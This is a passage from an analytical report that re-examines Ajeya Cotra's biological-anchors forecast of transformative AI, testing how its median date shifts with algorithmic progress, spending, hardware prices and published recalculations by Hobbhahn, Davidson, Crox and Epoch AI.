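Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, which already include the Transformer, so a forecast can't count that gain again. Without the gain from the Transformer, the reconstruction leaves about a tenfold improvement, some of which also predates 2020. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of progress can depend on the model used for comparison. A series of recent Transformers of one type, trained with increasing amounts of computation, appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer.

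The other problem is that Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress as a function of time alone. If the gains come from scale, they should slow when training runs grow more slowly. In the baseline, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and growth in physical computation then drops from 0.27 to 0.13 OOM a year. Gains tied to scale would slow by about half at that point, but the spreadsheet can't represent this slowdown.

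Studies also differ in what they count as progress. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both belong in Cotra's input, which covers reductions from any cause. But their experiment covers only pretraining, as does the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a further 10x increase in pretraining computation. Patel and Han list other reasons why their estimate is probably low, including the small scale of their runs and the absence of synthetic data.

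The statistical model behind the 3x figure assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes in Epoch AI's review that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A rate of algorithmic progress between 1.5x and 10x a year seems defensible for the frontier. The example below uses 3x because it is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale and because Alexander uses it.

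### The rate and the ceiling together

In the hand calculation, the gap is 8.7 OOM in 2025 and closes by 2052, with algorithmic progress contributing 2.7 OOM. If algorithms instead improve 3x a year, they add 0.477 OOM annually rather than 0.100, which roughly doubles the total rate from 0.371 to 0.748 OOM a year. With no ceiling on algorithmic progress, the gap then closes in 11.6 years and the median moves to about 2037.

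That result requires algorithmic progress to reduce the compute requirement by 5.5 OOM, or about 350,000x, between 2025 and 2037. If the reduction is capped at three OOM, algorithmic progress reaches that ceiling in 2031, and hardware and spending take until the end of 2049 to close the remaining 5.7 OOM. Under this cap, tripling efficiency every year brings the median forward by just over two years.

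With a three-OOM ceiling, the rate of algorithmic progress also has little effect on the median date. Any halving time below about two and a half years gives the same median, because progress reaches the ceiling before then. Every later estimate in the table of rates, from 1.5x to 60x a year, is fast enough, as is the 1.6-year halving time implied by the tournament's superforecasters.

The ceiling itself is worth much more:

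| Ceiling on gains after 2025, at 3x a year | Median year |
|---|---|
| 3 OOM | 2050 (end of 2049) |
| 4 OOM | 2042 |
| 5 OOM | 2039 |
| No ceiling | 2037 |

The step from three OOM to four moves the forecast more than seven years earlier because it falls in the slow period after 2042. The next step moves it less than four years earlier.

The hand calculation uses one ceiling, but Cotra uses six. The stand-in for the full model, which gives a baseline median of 2050, can apply each anchor's own halving time and ceiling, though it still rounds the lifetime anchor's halving time to three years.

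| Change | Hand calculation | Stand-in with Cotra's six ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 2050 |
| 3x a year, ceilings kept | 2050 | 2048 |
| Ceilings removed, halving times kept | 2052 | 2048 |
| Both | 2037 | 2036 or 2037 |

In the stand-in, changing only the rate of algorithmic progress or only its ceiling moves the median by about a year and a half, while changing both moves it by more than 13 years. A sensitivity analysis that varied one input at a time would rank both among the least influential inputs.

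Faster algorithmic progress matters more for early dates, because the ceilings hardly apply in the first few years. At 3x a year with Cotra's ceilings in place, the stand-in's probability of TAI by 2030 rises from 11% to 18%, and its probability by 2040 rises from 32% to 39%. The probability by 2100 doesn't change, because every anchor reaches its ceiling by then at either rate.

If progress has run at 3x a year since 2020, it reached the two-OOM ceiling for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in 2024, and the three-OOM ceiling for the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 2026. In that case, either the ceilings are too low or gains measured on language models don't carry over in full to a transformative model. Cotra's reasons for lengthening the halving times would support the second explanation.

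One comparison with roughly the right starting point is between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two used about the same amount of training computation, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives a gain of 2x to 5x a year from this, which is 1.5 to 3.5 OOM over five years. The lower end is half of the medium-horizon ceiling, and the upper end already exceeds it. Distillation may have inflated the figure, and GPT-3 was far from the best model that could have been trained with the same computation.

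There is reason to expect some limit, because Patel and Han point out that most of the text collections they tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by selecting from it. Synthetic data, which they didn't test, may get around this. But the measurements give no reason to put the limit at three OOM in particular. A reader who accepts 3x a year should probably raise the medium-horizon ceiling to at least four or five OOM, which puts the hand-calculated median at about 2039 to 2042.

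### Would correcting this one input have been enough?

Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast came out about twenty years too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He writes that she expected 30% a year, while the actual rate was 200%. He thinks correcting that alone would have brought the forecast "very close" to present expectations, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

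His growth comparison overstates how much of the error comes from algorithms. He compares an expected growth in effective compute of 3.6x a year with an actual 10.7x. The ratio is 3.0, the same factor he gives for algorithmic progress, so algorithms seem to account for the whole error. But the 3.6x is probably a slip, since Cotra's baseline inputs imply 2.35x (1.87x from physical computation multiplied by 1.26x from algorithms).

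Growth of 10.7x a year is about 4.6 times the expected 2.35x. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.4 and faster growth in physical computation for a factor of 1.9, so algorithms account for 57% of the error on a logarithmic scale. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would have raised expected growth to 5.6x a year.

Alexander doesn't discuss the ceilings, but the result depends on them. If they are removed too, the median is 2037, well within his range, and he is right that no other correction is needed. Also applying the 3x rate to the years from 2020 to 2025 brings the median to 2033 or 2034. If the ceilings stay, the median is 2048 to 2050, at or just past the late end of his range, and most of the twenty-year error remains. His diagnosis is therefore right if "algorithmic progress" means both the halving time and the ceilings, but not if it means the halving time alone.

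Crox's recalculation, which Alexander cites in support, gives 2030, but it changes several growth rates at once and uses Davidson's model instead of Cotra's.

The diagnosis also assumes algorithmic progress of 3x a year. At the 1.5x a year derived from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the median would be 2046 even with no ceiling, and Cotra's rates would look only slightly too slow.

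Cotra could have made part of this correction in 2020. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time without lengthening it, the hand calculation would have given 2043 with no ceiling and the end of 2049 with a ceiling of three orders of magnitude. Lengthening the halving time therefore moved the forecast later by about nine years in the first case and two in the second.

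## Changing spending and hardware prices

Spending and hardware prices together determine how much computation a developer can buy for one run. Growth in that amount depends on several inputs, which affect different parts of the forecast, though people often treat it as one trend.

| Input | Baseline | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | Probabilities before the mid-2040s |
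| Growth of that cost | Doubles every 2 years | The same years, and the median if growth is very slow |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of US output | Years after 2042 |
| Price of computation | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, halving every 2.5 years, up to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar | All years, with the upper limit mattering only late |

Years and percentages in this section are this report's calculations unless the text names a source. The baseline median is 2052 in the hand calculation and 2050 in the stand-in for the full model.

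### The starting cost and its growth

Reducing initial spending from $1 billion to $100 million leaves the median year unchanged, because spending still reaches its ceiling by then. But it lowers the stand-in's probability of TAI by 2030 from 11% to 8%, and by 2040 from 32% to 26%.

The growth rate matters less than one might expect, for the same reason.

| Doubling time of spending | Spending reaches the ceiling | Median year |
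|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 2052 |
| 2 years (baseline) | 2042 | 2052 |
| 4 years | 2063 | 2054 |
| 8.4 years | after 2100 | 2061 |

In the baseline, spending has been at its ceiling for ten years by the median date of 2052, so reaching the ceiling sooner doesn't bring the median forward. If spending doubles only every four years, the largest training run in 2052 costs about $110 billion instead of $540 billion. Improvements in hardware and algorithms make up that shortfall of 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) in a little over two years.

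### The spending ceiling

Cotra assumed that a single training run could cost at most 1% of the largest economy's output. She based this ceiling on two American megaprojects. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's output, spread over five years, and that the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

Cotra's ceiling of 1% of a year's output for the final training run is generous by her own reasoning. She expects a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final run, so a run at the ceiling implies a project costing 2% to 10% of a year's output. Even the low end exceeds the Manhattan Project's 1.7%. Holding the whole project to 1.7% would limit the final run to between 0.17% and 0.85%.

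But the median isn't very sensitive to the ceiling:

| Ceiling, as a share of output | Median by hand | Median in the stand-in | 75% year in the stand-in | Probability by 2100 in the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2057 | 2056 | not this century | 71% |
| 1% (baseline) | 2052 | 2050 | 2078 | 76% |
| 10% | 2048 | 2047 | 2070 | 80% |

A tenfold change in the spending ceiling changes the available compute by at most one order of magnitude, which takes only four or five years to cover near the median. The hand-calculated 2057 would be 2056 if algorithmic progress had no limit of its own. Raising the ceiling above about 7% of output has no further effect, because spending that doubles every two years wouldn't get that high before 2048. A ceiling of 0.17%, which strictly follows the Manhattan Project comparison, gives about 2056.

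A higher spending ceiling has no effect before 2042. It matters more later because the other sources of growth run out, so each order of magnitude takes longer to cover. Once algorithms and hardware have both reached their limits, a tenfold higher ceiling can determine whether a very demanding model becomes affordable this century.

The effect on the year is larger than the effect on the probability. Raising the ceiling tenfold adds about seven percentage points to the stand-in's probability for 2050 and four to its probability for 2100. The curve is so flat by 2100 that four points correspond to decades.

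### The price of computation and its plateau

Cotra's assumption that hardware prices halve every 2.5 years is a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster earlier one. Prices fell slowly from 2008 to 2018, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. The faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she didn't want to project the slower rate over most of a century. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning and allowed for new technologies such as optical computing.

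Cotra had little confidence in her spending and hardware price forecasts. She called them the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", since she hadn't interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own technical forecasts. She found the price forecast most plausible up to about 2040.

In 2022 Cotra made a large correction to the starting price, raising her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Hadshar gives three reasons. The original reference chip, Nvidia's V100, was already being replaced, and its successor gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies pay two to three times less than the rental price Cotra had used. Training runs had also begun to use about half of a chip's top speed, up from a third. Together these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 14. Using Cotra's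 new figure moves the hand-calculated median from 2052 to 2048.

The halving time has a larger effect, because hardware keeps improving until well after the median. Epoch AI measured halving times of 2.07 and 2.95 years for different groups of chips, which give medians of 2049 and 2054. A halving time of 4.1 years gives a median of 2063.

Like Hobbhahn, Matthew Barnett objects in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* to entering such quantities as single numbers, since including their uncertainty would make the published curve much wider. The medians above suggest he is right about hardware, since they vary by more than a decade across plausible halving times alone.

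The plateau, or the most FLOP a dollar can ever buy, has no effect on the median over most of its range, but then suddenly has a very large one.

| Total hardware improvement after 2025 | Median year |
|---|---|
| 6.4 OOM (baseline) | 2052 |
| 3.25 OOM | 2052 |
| 3 OOM | 2054 |
| 2.75 OOM | 2068 |
| 2.5 OOM | 2088 |
| 2.3 OOM | after 2100 |

Halving the hardware improvement Cotra allows, in orders of magnitude (OOM), would leave the median unchanged. But with less than about three OOM, hardware, spending and algorithms all reach their limits before the gap closes, leaving only economic growth to close it. The change is this abrupt because the hand calculation uses a single compute requirement. The full model spreads the requirement over many OOM, which makes the change more gradual.

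### Does the forecast rest on Moore's Law?

*On bio anchors*, a critique by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, focuses on the plateau. Aldred (2022) includes it among the many replies collected in *AI timelines by bio anchors*. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the critique argues that the whole model amounts to little more than the assumption that Moore's Law continues. (Moore's Law strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means falling prices of computation.) If computation keeps getting cheaper, it eventually becomes cheap enough for anything, including a simulation of evolution.

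Nostalgebraist changed the level at which hardware prices plateau and recorded the probability of transformative AI by 2100. Foreseeable improvements to silicon chips multiply to 144x, and Cotra assumes a further improvement of about 60,000x before the plateau.

| Hardware improvement allowed | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 144x, then 6x more | 52% |
| 144x, then 600x more | 66% |
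| 144x, then 60,000x more (baseline) | 78% |

The rise from 34% to 52% reflects the whole 864-fold improvement, or almost three orders of magnitude (OOM), not just the last sixfold improvement. Across the table, each OOM of hardware improvement adds roughly six to seven percentage points, as one would expect when the compute requirement is spread so widely.

These figures support a weaker claim than Nostalgebraist's. More than half of the probability of TAI by 2100 depends on hardware progress, and most of that depends on improvements nobody can yet describe. But with no hardware progress, bigger budgets and better algorithms still give a 34% chance of TAI by 2100. The forecast also doesn't require Moore's Law to continue indefinitely. If hardware plateaus at 864x, which it would reach in about 2044, the stand-in's probability for 2050 falls only from 50% to 45%, and its probability for 2040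 doesn't change.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that continued hardware progress is just one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth first. He thinks the model is useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He adds that AGI now seems on track to arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, so the issue didn't end up mattering much.

The second half of this reply is stronger than the meteor comparison in the first. The plateau doesn't matter if the gap closes in the 2030s, as the unchanged probability for 2040 shows. But nearly everyone agrees that a meteor strike is very unlikely in any given decade, while informed people disagree by several orders of magnitude about where hardware progress will stop. Alexander does concede the broader point, calling Nostalgebraist "spiritually correct" that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. He thinks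 the guess that mattered was algorithmic progress, though, which the critique raised almost as an aside.

A reader's comment under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives an economic reason for hardware progress to slow. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes roughly 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047, just before Cotra's median, and all of it by about 2080. Part of the historical fall in prices may therefore come from spending a growing share of the economy on making chips, which can't continue forever.

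Cotra's spreadsheet does not link the trends in spending and hardware prices. Rapid growth in spending on the largest training run ends in 2042, but hardware prices keep halving every 2.5 years until 2078. If the halving time doubled to five years once spending reached its ceiling, the hand-calculated median would be about 2056.

### The forecasting tournament

The largest set of outside estimates for these inputs comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. Hadshar used three of the tournament's questions, which asked about the price of computing speed, the cost of the largest AI experiment and efficiency at classifying images. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

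The participants gave a median and a range for each question. Hadshar's "most aggressive" inputs combine the low end of the price forecasts with the high end of the spending and efficiency forecasts, and her "most conservative" inputs use the opposite ends.

| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
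| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubling time | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| **Probability by 2030** | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| **Probability by 2050** | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
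| **Probability by 2100** | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| **Median year** | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The table keeps Hadshar's 2.5-year doubling time for Cotra's spending. The hand calculation gives 2064 for the most aggressive inputs, close to the published 2065.

Hadshar treats the outer columns as equivalent to a 90% interval. They probably span a wider interval, because every input has to be extreme in the same direction at once.

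The experts' forecasts tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's but led to similar outputs. The exception is their most aggressive inputs, which give a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050 and are the only inputs from the tournament to produce a higher probability than Cotra's. Only five or six of the experts who answered these questions specialised in AI, too few to analyse separately.

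According to Hadshar, spending growth made the biggest difference to the output, and the price halving time made most of the remaining difference. The hand calculation gives the same result only when it starts from the superforecasters' inputs. The middle column below shows the result of changing one of Cotra's inputs to the superforecasters' value. The last column shows the result of starting with all of the superforecasters' values and restoring one to Cotra's.

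| Input | Changed alone (baseline 2052) | Restored alone (superforecasters' set 2088) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cost | 2052 | 2075 |
| Spending growth | 2061 | 2061 |
| Starting price | 2051 | 2090 |
| Price halving time | 2063 | 2069 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2050 | 2088 |

Starting from Cotra's inputs, the slower fall in prices delays the median by 11 years, and the slower growth in spending delays it by only nine. Starting from the superforecasters' inputs, restoring Cotra's spending growth brings the median forward by 27 years, and restoring her price trend brings it forward by 19. Spending matters more in their version because it never gets near its ceiling, so any extra spending affects the forecast. The difference is even clearer for the starting cost, which barely changes Cotra's median but changes theirs by 13 years.

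Cotra started from what a company could afford if it had a chance to build a transformative model, and worked backwards. Many superforecasters instead applied a modest multiplier to the cost of existing training runs. Some argued that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that a shortage of text would keep models small. As a result, even the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs imply that the largest run in 2050 will cost about $1 billion, the amount Cotra expected for 2025.

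### Questions that don't match the inputs

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched an input to Cotra's model. The price question covered retail prices at a chip's release, not the lower prices that large companies pay. It also left out savings specific to machine learning, such as lower-precision arithmetic, which Cotra had included in her halving time. The price and spending forecasts went no further than 2050, and Hadshar extended them to 2100.

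The match is worst for algorithms, where forecasts about image classification up to 2030 stand in for progress on TAI over the rest of the century. To check how much this matters, Hadshar lengthened the halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made to her own sources. The output hardly changed because, by the hand calculation, algorithms reach a three-OOM ceiling decades before 2088 at either rate.

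Unreleased models may explain part of the gap in starting costs. Cotra guessed that the largest secret training runs cost two to eight times as much as published ones, and the superforecasters don't mention such runs in their reasoning. Multiplying their $35 million estimate by eight gives $280 million, which is close to Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million but well below her best guess.

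In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined TAI as annual growth in world output of more than 15%. Their answers weren't fully consistent, since they gave a lower probability, 3%, to such growth by 2100. But the roughly tenfold gap between their forecast and the model's output suggests that they rejected the model or its training requirement, and changing the spending and price inputs can't capture that.

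Some of the forecasts had already proved wrong by 2023. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. It put the best price-performance of any chip at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, well above their 90% range. Their forecasts were off partly because many of them had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted future prices higher than those buyers were already paying. Cotra's original price for 2025 was even further off, although her 2022 revision was close. The $1 billion training run she forecast was still more than ten times the cost of any known run, and she had become less confident in that forecast after technology stocks fell in 2022.

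This is a good reason to give the tournament's median of 2090 little weight as a forecast. The long-run growth rates start from the failed forecasts, so the errors carry over. As a sensitivity test, the study still shows that someone can accept Cotra's entire training requirement and get a median 40 years later than hers.

### What runs cost now

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a comparison from Crox, which draws on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for later years. The physical computation of the largest training runs grows 3.6x a year in this comparison. Alexander concludes that Cotra was "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar, but left out the growing length of training runs.

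He defines spending as the money companies put into chips and data centres, whereas Cotra's input is the cost of the computation in one training run. A company keeps its chips for years and also uses them for smaller models, experiments and customers. Suppose it buys a $10 billion cluster that lasts four years and trains one model on it for three months. The run uses a sixteenth of the cluster's life, so it costs about $625 million. Entering the full $10 billion as the starting cost raises the stand-in's probability for 2030 from 11% to 16% but doesn't change the median.

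Cotra's spending input already includes run length, because a run that takes twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Dividing the 3.6x by 1.32x, her yearly rate of price improvement, leaves growth of about 2.7x a year in the cost of the largest run. That is almost twice the 1.41x a year she assumed after 2025, but slower than the roughly 4x a year she expected before then, when spending had to double about every six months to reach $1 billion. Most of the measured growth came before 2025, so it isn't a fair test of her later rate.

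At the same growth rate of 2.7x a year, GPT-3's cost of about $4.6 million in 2020 would rise to about $700 million by 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 would rise to about $1 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says physical computation grew 5x a year, which would raise the two results to $3.6 billion and $2.7 billion. Cotra's $1 billion is within this range, and the superforecasters' $35 million is at least twenty times too low.

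If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 2.7x a year after 2025, it would reach 1% of US output, or almost $290 billion, by about 2031. The stand-in's probability of TAI by 2030 would rise from 11% to 18%, but its probability for 2040 would rise by only two percentage points and its median wouldn't change.

Prices are harder to compare. Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is for the best chip available, while the cost of a real training run also includes networking and idle chip time. At that price, $50 million would have bought 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2022. Training compute growing 3.6x to 5x a year from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP wouldn't reach that level until about 2025 or 2026, so the price and spending estimates can't simply be multiplied.

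Comparing the computation itself is safer because it doesn't require estimating a price. Cotra's starting values imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The same growth from GPT-3 gives between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so her figure was between 0.1 and 0.8 orders of magnitude too high. If developers only spent less than she expected, the median doesn't change, because spending catches up before 2052. If computation was more expensive than she expected, the median moves later by up to about four years.

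## Changing several inputs at once: the published recalculations

Most people who disagree with Cotra's forecast disagree with more than one of its inputs. Five published recalculations, not counting the tournament study, change several inputs together, and their medians range from 2028 to about 2090. Results from the hand calculation or the stand-in are this report's own calculations.

| Recalculation | What changed | What stayed the same | Median |
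|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's alternative runs | A conservative and an aggressive set of inputs | The model | about 2090 and 2040 |
| Hobbhahn | Halving times, efficiency multiplier, anchor weights | The model and most other inputs | 2036 |
| Davidson | How hardware and algorithms improve | A fixed compute requirement | about 2040 |
| Crox | Growth rates and the requirement | Davidson's model | late 2028 |
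| Direct Approach | Where the requirement comes from, and newer growth rates | Requirement compared with effective compute | 2036 |

### Cotra's conservative and aggressive runs

Cotra published two alternatives to her best guess, to mark the edges of what she found plausible.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | about 2090 | about 2050 | about 2040 |
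| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The three versions are completed copies of the same spreadsheet, so they can differ in weights, shifts to the requirement, growth rates and ceilings. The largest training run in 2025 costs $300 million in the conservative version and $1 billion in the best guess. Even from the lower starting point, spending would reach its ceiling before 2052, so nearly all of the 40-year delay in the conservative median must come from other inputs.

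The two runs are about equally far from the best guess in orders of magnitude (OOM), although the conservative one looks more extreme. In the hand calculation, a median of 2040 corresponds to a requirement 1,000 times lower than the best guess, and a median of 2090 to one between 1,000 and 10,000 times higher. Lowering the requirement by three OOM moves the median about a decade earlier, while raising it by three to four OOM moves the median about four decades later.

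Cotra wrote that any probability of TAI by 2036 from 2% to 45% could be defensible, though she did not offer the runs as the ends of a confidence interval. The top of that range is more than twenty times the bottom, whereas the top of her range for 2100 is only 1.5 times the bottom. Karnofsky stresses that essentially every angle in the report puts a high probability on TAI this century. That is true of Cotra's own range, but the tournament's most conservative inputs gave only 31%.

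Her personal forecast later moved to the edge of this range. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 survey of forecasts by the research group Convergence Analysis, lists her 2022 probabilities as 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, which gives the same median as the aggressive run.

### Hobbhahn's adaptation

Hobbhahn changed four things in Cotra's model and published three versions of the result.

| | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal view |
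|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Price halving time (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lifetime weight | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short-horizon weight | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome weight | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-horizon weight | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long-horizon weight | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
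| Evolution weight | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| **10% year** | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| **Median year** | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| **75% year** | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

Hobbhahn gives the multiplier in orders of magnitude relative to the brain (+1 for Cotra and −0.5 for his best guess). The table shows these values as factors.

The hand calculation can estimate the effects of three of the four changes, but not the effect of the new weights. Lowering the multiplier by 1.5 OOM cuts the neural network requirements by 2.7 OOM, which narrows the gap from 8.7 OOM to 6.0. With his halving times for prices and algorithms, that gap closes in 2038. His weights would have to account for the remaining two-year difference.

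The stand-in can handle all four changes, and it gives 2036 for his best guess, the same as his published median. But it starts from 2050 instead of 2052, so it reproduces about 14 years of the 16-year shift. The table below shows the results of making each of his changes alone in Cotra's model, and of returning each input to Cotra's value while keeping his values for the other three.

| Input | Changed alone (from 2050) | Restored alone (from 2036) |
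|---|---|---|
| Efficiency multiplier | 2040 | 2046 |
| Anchor weights | 2045 or 2046 | 2038 or 2039 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2048 | 2038 or 2039 |
| Price halving time | 2052 | 2036 |

When the two columns are averaged and the result is scaled up to 16 years, the multiplier accounts for roughly 11 years, the weights for four and algorithms for two, while slower hardware progress subtracts one. This split assumes that Hobbhahn kept Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. Without them, algorithms would account for more of the 16 years.

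So most of the shift depends on the input with perhaps the weakest evidence. Hobbhahn's best guess is that an artificial network could match the brain with a third of its computation. The lowest multiplier that Christiano's comparisons support is 1, three times Hobbhahn's. Keeping Cotra's multiplier but accepting everything else in Hobbhahn's adaptation gives 2046 in the stand-in.

The later part of the curve moves much further than the median. His 75% year is 33 years earlier than Cotra's, because her curve rises so slowly by then.

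The stand-in gives 2037 for the inputs listed in the personal view, four years before the published median. Hobbhahn says he adjusted the personal view for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and the uncertainty in the halving times, and that readers should ignore its exact weights. Those adjustments probably explain the gap, although the stand-in could also be off by a few years.

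He says he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the forecast, and that he would have published a later date if they had implied one. Once enough computation is available, he allows up to four more years for developers to build and train the model and for it to affect the economy. In December 2023 he added that he now considered even his aggressive version too slow, and put his median at 2030 or earlier.

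### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Davidson's 2023 model replaces Cotra's fixed growth rates with rates that depend on research spending and automation. In the model, investors spend much more on chips and research once AI can do a small but valuable share of the economy's work. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. In his simulations, AI goes from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them about 2.5 times faster than it would without automation.

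His requirement for full automation is 10³⁶ FLOP, higher than the 2 × 10³⁵ implied by Cotra's median, but his median is still about 2040. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. If training compute grew from there at a steady 2.5x a year, Crox's figure for the original version, it would reach 10³⁶ FLOP in about 2049 (own arithmetic). Rising investment and automated research therefore seem to bring the date forward by about nine years.

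In this model, narrowing the gap in difficulty between 20% and full automation delays full automation if the requirement for full automation stays fixed. The transition is shorter but starts later, so AI has less time to help with research beforehand. Davidson finds that shortening the transition by two years in this way delays full automation by three years.

In 2025, Crox kept Davidson's model but made two changes, and reported the effect of each separately. His update is therefore the most useful of these recalculations for working out which inputs matter.

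| Change to Davidson's model | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth change uses Epoch AI's measurements. Physical computation in the largest runs was growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x a year, for a combined rate of roughly 12x a year. Crox entered this as faster growth in the share of chips used for training and in the resources going into research. He left the returns to software research at Davidson's value, where doubling research effort yields 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

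Crox based the new requirement on what AI could already do. He estimated that training the systems of late 2024 with 2022 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, and that these systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Crox calculated that about 5.3 orders of magnitude remained from 2.5%, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's.

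Together the changes bring the forecast forward by about 11 years, less than the 13 years they add up to separately. Faster growth brings it forward by five years when the requirement is high but only three after the requirement has fallen, because less growth is then needed to reach it. Lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight years or six, depending on the order. Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth figures, which is near the top of the 28% to 46% range his results support.

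The corrected growth figures alone give late 2034, not the 2030 date that Alexander attributes to them in Astral Codex Ten. The 2030 date is the mean across Crox's scenarios, all of which also lower the requirement. Alexander's diagnosis of Cotra's error could still be right, since 2034 lies within the range he considers current, but the recalculation supports it less strongly than he suggests.

The 2.5% share accounts for more of the shift than the growth rates do, but it is less certain. The growth rates come from data on actual training runs, although the algorithmic part is uncertain. The 2.5% is a judgement that Crox based on research engineering tests and interviews with researchers. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and conceded that the figure was hard to ground empirically. He wrote that the prediction would shift substantially if the true share was 0.25% or 15%.

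Automated research matters much less in the updated version. Without it, 5.3 OOM at 12x a year would take 4.9 years from late 2024, giving late 2029, only a year after the model's date. Crox estimates that automation brings his central date forward by one or two years. The feedback has little time to build up because the requirement is close and progress is already fast.

Another combination of inputs gives almost the same date. In a comment on Davidson's work, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and suggested two optional changes. One cut the gap between 20% and full automation from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100, and the other doubled the returns to software research. The model then reached full automation in mid-2028 without Crox's growth rates. Two runs giving the same year is therefore weak evidence that either has the right inputs.

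### A requirement from scaling laws

In place of the anchors, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make. The closer L is to E, the more text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's.

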